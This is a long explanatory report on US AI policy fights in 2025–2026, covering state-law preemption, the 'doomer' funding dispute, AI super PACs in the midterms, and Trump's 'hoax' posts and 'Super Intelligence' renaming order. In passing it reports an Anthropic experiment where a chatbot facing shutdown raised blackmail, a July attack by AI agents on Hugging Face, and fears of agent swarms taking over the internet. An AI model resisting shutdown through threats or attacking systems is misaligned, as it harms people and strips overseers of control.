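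A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump turned to lawsuits and threats to withhold federal funding. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband funding, much as they would have under Cruz's plan. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

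The order's reasoning draws on the earlier "woke AI" dispute. Trump's example of a bad state law was a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to give false results. He also wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The first three are close to Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives", so the White House had apparently taken its July defeat into account.

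Trump told his advisers that their draft law should leave alone state laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on how state governments buy and use AI. They could add other exceptions. The exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised that there would be no such lawsuits. "Kids safety, we're going to protect," he said, as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

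The exceptions don't cover laws on artists' voices, despite the line about copyright, or laws on catastrophic risk. New York legislators had just sent their governor a bill on catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act, which has since become law. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* argued that a year of fights over such bills had "further hardened industry and White House opposition" while producing little. The exceptions fit Transformer's guess that powerful conservatives were protecting state laws on children but not those on extreme risks.

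Some Republicans had more influence over the order than is apparent from its final text. Smith noted that Trump and Sacks had "quietly scaled back" an earlier version. The changes didn't satisfy Bannon, who responded to the signing by attacking Sacks in a text message to Axios.

### What Congress offered in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a main supporter of the House moratorium, published a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The act would override state laws on AI development for three years, instead of the moratorium's ten, and replace them with federal requirements. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft included audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework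 that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

Limiting preemption to AI development was an improvement on the 2025 ban, because the argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for development. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

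In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would override state AI laws, but it would also require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. The power to block releases is stronger than anything in Biden's order, which only required companies to report. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then.

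In 16 months, the concessions tied to preempting state AI laws had grown from none to a federal veto over dangerous models. This was probably because the Senate defeat had shown that a ban without concessions couldn't pass, and because models like Mythos had frightened people who cared little about state laws.

Congress still had no national standard in early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard may also become more likely. A strong standard could split the conservatives who defeated the moratorium. Blackburn objected that Congress had offered nothing in place of the state laws, so a federal law with real protections for children and artists would address her objection. Greene would object even to a good federal law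 because she wanted less power in Washington.

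## The "doomer" charge, the super PACs and the 2026 midterms

In 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts were "paid to be doomers", using a pejorative for people who warn that AI may cause a catastrophe. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a few rich donors had paid to make the public afraid of AI, that Anthropic profits from this fear, and that former Biden officials help turn it into rules. Trump has since taken up the charge by calling the dangers a "hoax". Because Sacks objects to the people behind AI safety, anyone who believes him has a reason to reject it whatever it is called.

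### What Sacks alleged

The quarrel became public in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published an essay about AI. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

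Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President Vance. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

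Sacks had some reason to be annoyed, since Anthropic had opposed the failed federal ban on state AI laws. But he overstated the company's influence, because Republican states had passed AI laws for their own reasons.

A month later Sacks broadened the charge, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate advanced AI or halt it.

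His claim covers who funds the safety groups, where Biden's officials went, whom the proposed rules would favour, and whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Some of these parts hold up much better than others.

### Who pays for the safety groups

Sacks is mostly right about the money. By Weiss-Blatt's count, a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt places these donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Some members have concluded that preventing catastrophes should come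 first.

Some of these donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that in January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to help with safety strategy. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy.

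Sacks wasn't the first to object to the donors' influence. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused Open Philanthropy of using charity to protect the profits of AI companies and their investors. Pirate Wires expects newly rich AI employees to give heavily to the same causes through groups such as Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name.

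Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and sees enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Groups that share a donor don't necessarily take orders from that donor, though they may hesitate to criticise a company the donor has invested in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he added, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that many advocates risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

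The weakest part of the funding charge is the idea that donors manufactured the public's distrust. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what American charities achieved. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the donors' main concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, likewise found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, so any effort by the donors to make Americans fear extinction had little success.

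For most of the past decade, the donors' money went towards persuading officials and academics. Some groups have only recently tried to reach everyone else. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other digital content, and ControlAI, a British group, has paid popular YouTube channels to cover the subject.

### Biden's officials at Anthropic

In March 2026 Sacks asked his followers to guess where Biden's AI staff went after the administration ended, and answered, "Anthropic." MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that the post had drawn nearly 60 million views.

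Several former Biden officials did go to Anthropic. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide and the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to the company. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires annoyed Trump's AI officials.

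These people joined Anthropic after leaving government, so their new jobs don't show that the company wrote Biden's policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a more troubling account of the earlier period. It reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, brought in Buchanan to work on AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Both men had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics called those ties a conflict of interest. The ties deserve scrutiny, but Matheny left the White House in June 2022, 16 months before Biden signed his AI order. People from the same small field may also favour the same policies without anyone telling them to.

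Anthropic has recruited Republicans too. It put a policy official from Trump's first term on its board and hired lobbying firms from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. It also announced a national security advisory council that includes Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and Richard Fontaine, who advised John McCain, alongside former Biden officials. Some of this may be an attempt to repair relations with Trump, but it still makes Anthropic look more like a company that wants allies in both parties than an arm of the Democratic Party.

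### Would the rules favour large firms?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a plan for legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that it would have Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Terry's (2026) *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, in the conservative magazine *National Review*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

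Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture", this time arguing that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His economic reasoning is sound, since a million-dollar audit is a minor expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up with ten employees.

The strength of this objection depends on which companies a law covers. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a bill that Anthropic had written, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks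 Warns* (2026). He has a point, because more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. But Congress could raise the threshold over time or exempt companies with small revenues. New York's RAISE Act, one of the state laws that safety groups fought hardest for, already applies only to large developers.

VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, since users can remove the safeguards. A law that exempts small models to protect start-ups would miss some of these, and a broader exemption would miss more.

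Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue companies for harm their products cause, than have the government approve models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But large firms can also absorb lawsuits more easily than small ones, so his own objection partly applies to liability. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk, Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

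The proposed wait between models also fits the capture theory poorly, because it would hurt whichever company was ahead the most and give its rivals time to catch up.

### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

Amodei was worried about AI before he had a company to protect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. He reports that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company doesn't do that lightly in the middle of a race, though outsiders can't tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic.

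Some of the sharpest doubts about Amodei's motives come from the left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much money. These theories are hard to reconcile, since Karpf credits Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row. Almost any financial position could give a company a motive for wanting rules, so having a motive proves little. The same applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist whose industry invests in the start-ups he wants to protect.

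OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, on the same day Amodei published his plan. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Someone who suspects regulatory capture would expect large companies to agree on rules, but would not expect their staff to want to stop training new models, as some do.

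The accusation of fear-mongering is fairer when applied to some of the people who spread the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators about a video that flopped at first. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views.

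In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of the fear about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Being sincere or having shares to sell doesn't determine whether someone is right about AI. Amodei's motives matter when he proposes the wording of a law, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which testers can check directly.

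### The rival super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one focused on AI, campaigns against strict AI rules. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and its other big donors include Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. Brockman has also signed a public appeal for limits on AI.

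Anthropic supports the rival network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Gage, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they saw as too friendly to the industry.

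| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Results in the 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
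| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money toxic for candidates | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Trackers disagree about the total spent. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts it at $72.3 million up to 6 November 2026, with $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats as of 5 November, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. A figure of $250 million also circulated after the election, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses it for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of that.

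The people Sacks calls doomers, along with their allies, outspent his side. They spent on Republicans as well as Democrats. Both main networks have one arm for each party, and Public First backed several Republicans in close races.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined figure at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

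After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who attributes this to AI's unpopularity. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the advertisements were about

The larger advertising campaigns that autumn were about other subjects. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That was nearly twice the AI super PACs' total spending. Trump's super PAC spent hundreds of millions of dollars promoting him and his agenda.

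In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centres than about people's living expenses. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown told voters that Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and pointed to a giant data centre under construction in Wood County. These attacks are about living costs and favours for the rich, and a viewer could agree with them without having an opinion on whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

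### The results

Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Husted lost, as did Graham, although Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million to support her. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by 4 November, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

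Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. All 11 of their targets lost, although that is only ten candidates because both groups targeted Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for the party, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders, according to Mills. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

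### Did voters endorse AI safety?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but a candidate's party predicted the result much better than Public First's support did. Four of the Republicans it supported lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Its winning Democrats included Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 1047, the vetoed bill on extreme risks. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, its Republicans should have done well too.

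Newsweek's scorecard also makes it difficult to read a Democratic victory as a vote for AI safety. It rated every sitting member of Congress from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for an AI booster, using their votes and public statements. The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On this evidence, a voter who cared about AI safety had little reason to prefer either party. However, the averages hide differences within the parties, since Republican sceptics like Josh Hawley and boosters like Ted Cruz partly cancel out, and the scores don't cover challengers.

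Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were AI boosters. That means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers will be too.

The evidence that data centres mattered is stronger, though polls differed widely on how much. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when NBC asked voters before the election to name the single most important issue, only 3% chose AI data centres, and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found afterwards that AI drove 1% of votes. These results are compatible because voters can consider an issue major without considering it the most important.

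Living costs were probably more important. They were the most common top concern among voters in the NBC poll, and the main objection to data centres is that they may raise electricity prices, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason argues that anger about data centres fed a wider anger about prices, but accepts that Trump and his party were unpopular on almost everything. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is awkward for its thesis. Reason attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to run such ads.

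The evidence supports a weaker version of Public First's claim. In Buchanan's post-election polling, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers as industries Democrats should crack down on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met voters who felt that the world was "less and less in their control" but weren't angry about anything specific that AI had done. Such voters might well support a safety law, although they weren't voting for one in November.

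CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, and most voted for Republican candidates anyway. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the local measures, which let conservatives vote against the AI industry without voting for a Democrat.

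## Trump's "hoax" posts and the order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that an AI takeover, the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad" were a "HOAX". Fifteen days later he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until then, Vance, Sacks and others had made most of the administration's case against AI safety. Trump's posts gave Republicans a much simpler signal, though many of those in Congress didn't follow it.

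### The September warnings

The warnings that provoked Trump came from inside the AI industry and followed a July attack by AI agents built by OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that early in September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products might threaten human survival. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at roughly 10%, according to Raw Story.

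On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes his fear that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

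In Ireland the next day, Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Basu (2026) remarked in *Washington's AI paralysis* that it was unclear whom he meant, because the calls to slow down were coming from the leaders of America's top AI companies.

### What Trump posted

On Monday 14 September, Trump published a series of posts about AI. In the main one he called the fear of an AI takeover "no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA", and also compared it to Ukraine and both of his impeachments. He promised that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet. Elsewhere he called himself the "Hoax Buster", likened the warnings to those about climate change, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that he said pleased only China. That day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking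 at a conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Huang put the call on speaker and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This fits poorly with Sacks's argument that Anthropic wants regulation because the company would profit from it. If strict rules would ruin these companies, their leaders were arguing against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take a warning more seriously.

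Trump's claims about control were narrower than the word "hoax" suggests. He wrote that AI needs no "guardrails" except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he also boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That boast makes sense only if an AI company can do something dangerous. In these posts, Trump claimed that he should control AI himself as much as he denied that it needs controlling.

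### How "hoax" changed the question

Basu described the posts as rewriting a complicated debate in the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement. Trump had told his supporters that Democrats, officials and journalists invented or inflated a series of scandals to bring him down, so they already knew what he meant by a hoax. By adding AI to the series, he invited them to reach the same conclusion without considering anything an AI system had done. His main post doesn't mention the July attack.

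Trump also made it riskier for Republicans to disagree with him. Worrying about losing control of AI had been an opinion about software, but after 14 September it could look like siding with the people who had investigated and impeached him. Doubting the danger therefore became a way to show loyalty.

Trump developed the comparison with climate change in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September. *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported him saying that "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years were now predicting that AI would kill everyone. He had a point about predictions, since many forecasts of catastrophe have failed, and nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction within a decade until the decade is over. But the people warning about AI were a different group, which included Musk and the heads of companies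 that need the data centres Trump wants built.

Basu suggests that Trump sees the AI boom as his achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a guess about his motives, but it would explain why he responded to forecasts about AI by listing personal grievances.

### Republicans who rejected the word

Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. In Raw Story's account of the interviews, Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Two House members who have stayed close to Trump on most issues, Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, also disagreed with him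 on the record. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax", though he was retiring and so had less to lose.

Some Republicans wanted legislation. On the day of the posts John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." Trump had put the word "guardrails" in scornful quotation marks that morning. Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would make the models' developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. He still wanted a "light touch", and thought that some people always describe the worst case.

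Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. Hawley avoided a direct fight with the White House by praising it for already doing some of this testing informally. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, went further than Thune or Hawley, saying Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up.

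The dozen or so lawmakers who disagreed are a small share of the more than 200 Republicans in Congress, and reporters looking for dissent tend to find the people most willing to voice it. Disagreeing also carried fairly little risk, because nobody had to vote. Senate Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, Roll Call reported, and the House left Washington that week until after the election. Even so, the loyalty test was not working very well, since the party's Senate leader failed it on the first day.

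The party was still split in early October, when Politico described Hawley's "populist push" against AI as a source of division, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

### Republicans who blamed the companies

Other Republicans also dismissed the warnings, but their reasons were closer to Sacks's than to Trump's. Senator Ted Cruz told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he heard "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, companies that asked for regulation had really wanted to avoid competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI firms were "generating their own demand for future security products".

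Some senators who were suspicious of the companies were still open to rules. Cruz was helping Thune and Klobuchar with their bill. Budd had asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research again. He opposed a slowdown because China wasn't slowing down, but he wanted companies to focus their engineers' efforts "on safety", a word he used without apparent discomfort.

Scott also argued that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill their families. He meant this to cast doubt on the companies' sincerity, and it is a fair challenge to executives who issue warnings and keep building. But anyone who believes the warnings could use the same argument to demand that the companies stop.

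Mike Johnson, the House speaker, tried to defend Trump without quite repeating him. He said AI companies could "self-police", but also that "we may need to do something". In his version of Trump's posts, the hoax was only the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Even the Anthropic researcher who gave a 10% chance of extinction could accept that version, since it leaves a 90% chance of survival. Trump's own wording was much broader, and his phrase "all other things bad" seems to cover cyberattacks and weapons too.

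Vance placed himself between Trump and the sceptics. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called this a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump's politics. Galbraith writes for the left-leaning magazine Salon and isn't sympathetic to Vance, but Vance's policy does seem to have changed less than his tone. When the White House presented its renaming order on 29 September, he praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

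### Choosing a new name

Trump announced the new name in his UN speech. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He also said "we have to be careful", but he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in".

The White House gave a more technical reason in the order, saying that the systems' abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). The computer scientist John McCarthy had used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. Few people would dispute that AI has outgrown what he had in mind, but it is still artificial in the sense of being made by people.

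Trump also had a political reason for the new name. Walker noted that he began pushing for it amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and that advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

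Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, suggesting "supreme" and "superior" as well as "super". "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls, according to Walker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" beat "superior" in another, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that Trump held that vote after he had announced the winner at the UN. Probably only his followers took part, so the polls don't show what most Americans, or even most Republicans, would like to call AI.

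### What the order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

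So far, the government had changed the words but not their legal meaning. This is close to an equivalency frame, except that the president had publicly approved the new words.

*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives, who also signed a separate accord. Stanciuc lists six technology leaders whose signatures appeared beside Trump's on a page he posted that day: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Deadline, also quoted by Political Wire, described a "morally binding" pact in which the companies would regulate themselves. Trump seems to have objected less to precautions than to laws requiring them. If the dangers were entirely a hoax, the companies would have little reason to regulate themselves, and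 he would have little reason to praise them for it.

### The clash with "superintelligence"

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean an intelligence that surpasses human abilities, and it is what people who warn of extinction fear most. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke that idea.

The order's term "super intelligence" covers both a program that flags suspicious tax returns and any future system that can outthink every scientist alive. An official who wants to write about only the second kind now needs another word for it. The confusion could also affect legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence, by which they mean systems far beyond most of today's. A reader used to the government's vocabulary could think they want to ban the tax program too.

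The new name also works against Trump's earlier effort to stop people from fearing an AI takeover, because it gives all AI the name of the thing they feared. Many safety researchers would agree with the order's claim that the technology has far exceeded expectations, but they usually offer it as a reason for caution.

State laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules all use the term "artificial intelligence". Wiley's lawyers point out that if federal documents use a different term, companies will have to work out whether the two always mean the same thing, particularly if Congress adopts a new definition.

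### Who complied

Parts of the government complied quickly. NIST said on its website that it was updating its communications to include the new term. CAISI became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. Kratsios had given a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September that Wiley treats as an outline of the administration's approach to SI. He defended American efforts to test models and coordinate on cybersecurity, but opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The administration was therefore still promoting, under a third or fourth name, some of the work that people used to call AI safety.

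The order doesn't bind anyone outside the executive branch, and much of the press, including conservative outlets, ignored it. *National Review* was still writing about Amodei's wish to "Regulate AI" two months later.

On 8 October Trump called people who used the old term "THE ENEMY", which, if he meant it literally, included much of the conservative press. Supporters had to infer from the "hoax" posts that doubting AI risk was the loyal position, but this time he told them outright that a person's choice of words showed which side they were on. Renaming AI safety to make it more acceptable is therefore risky, because a politician can turn a new word into a sign of loyalty as easily as an old one.

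### "Joint guardrails"

In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

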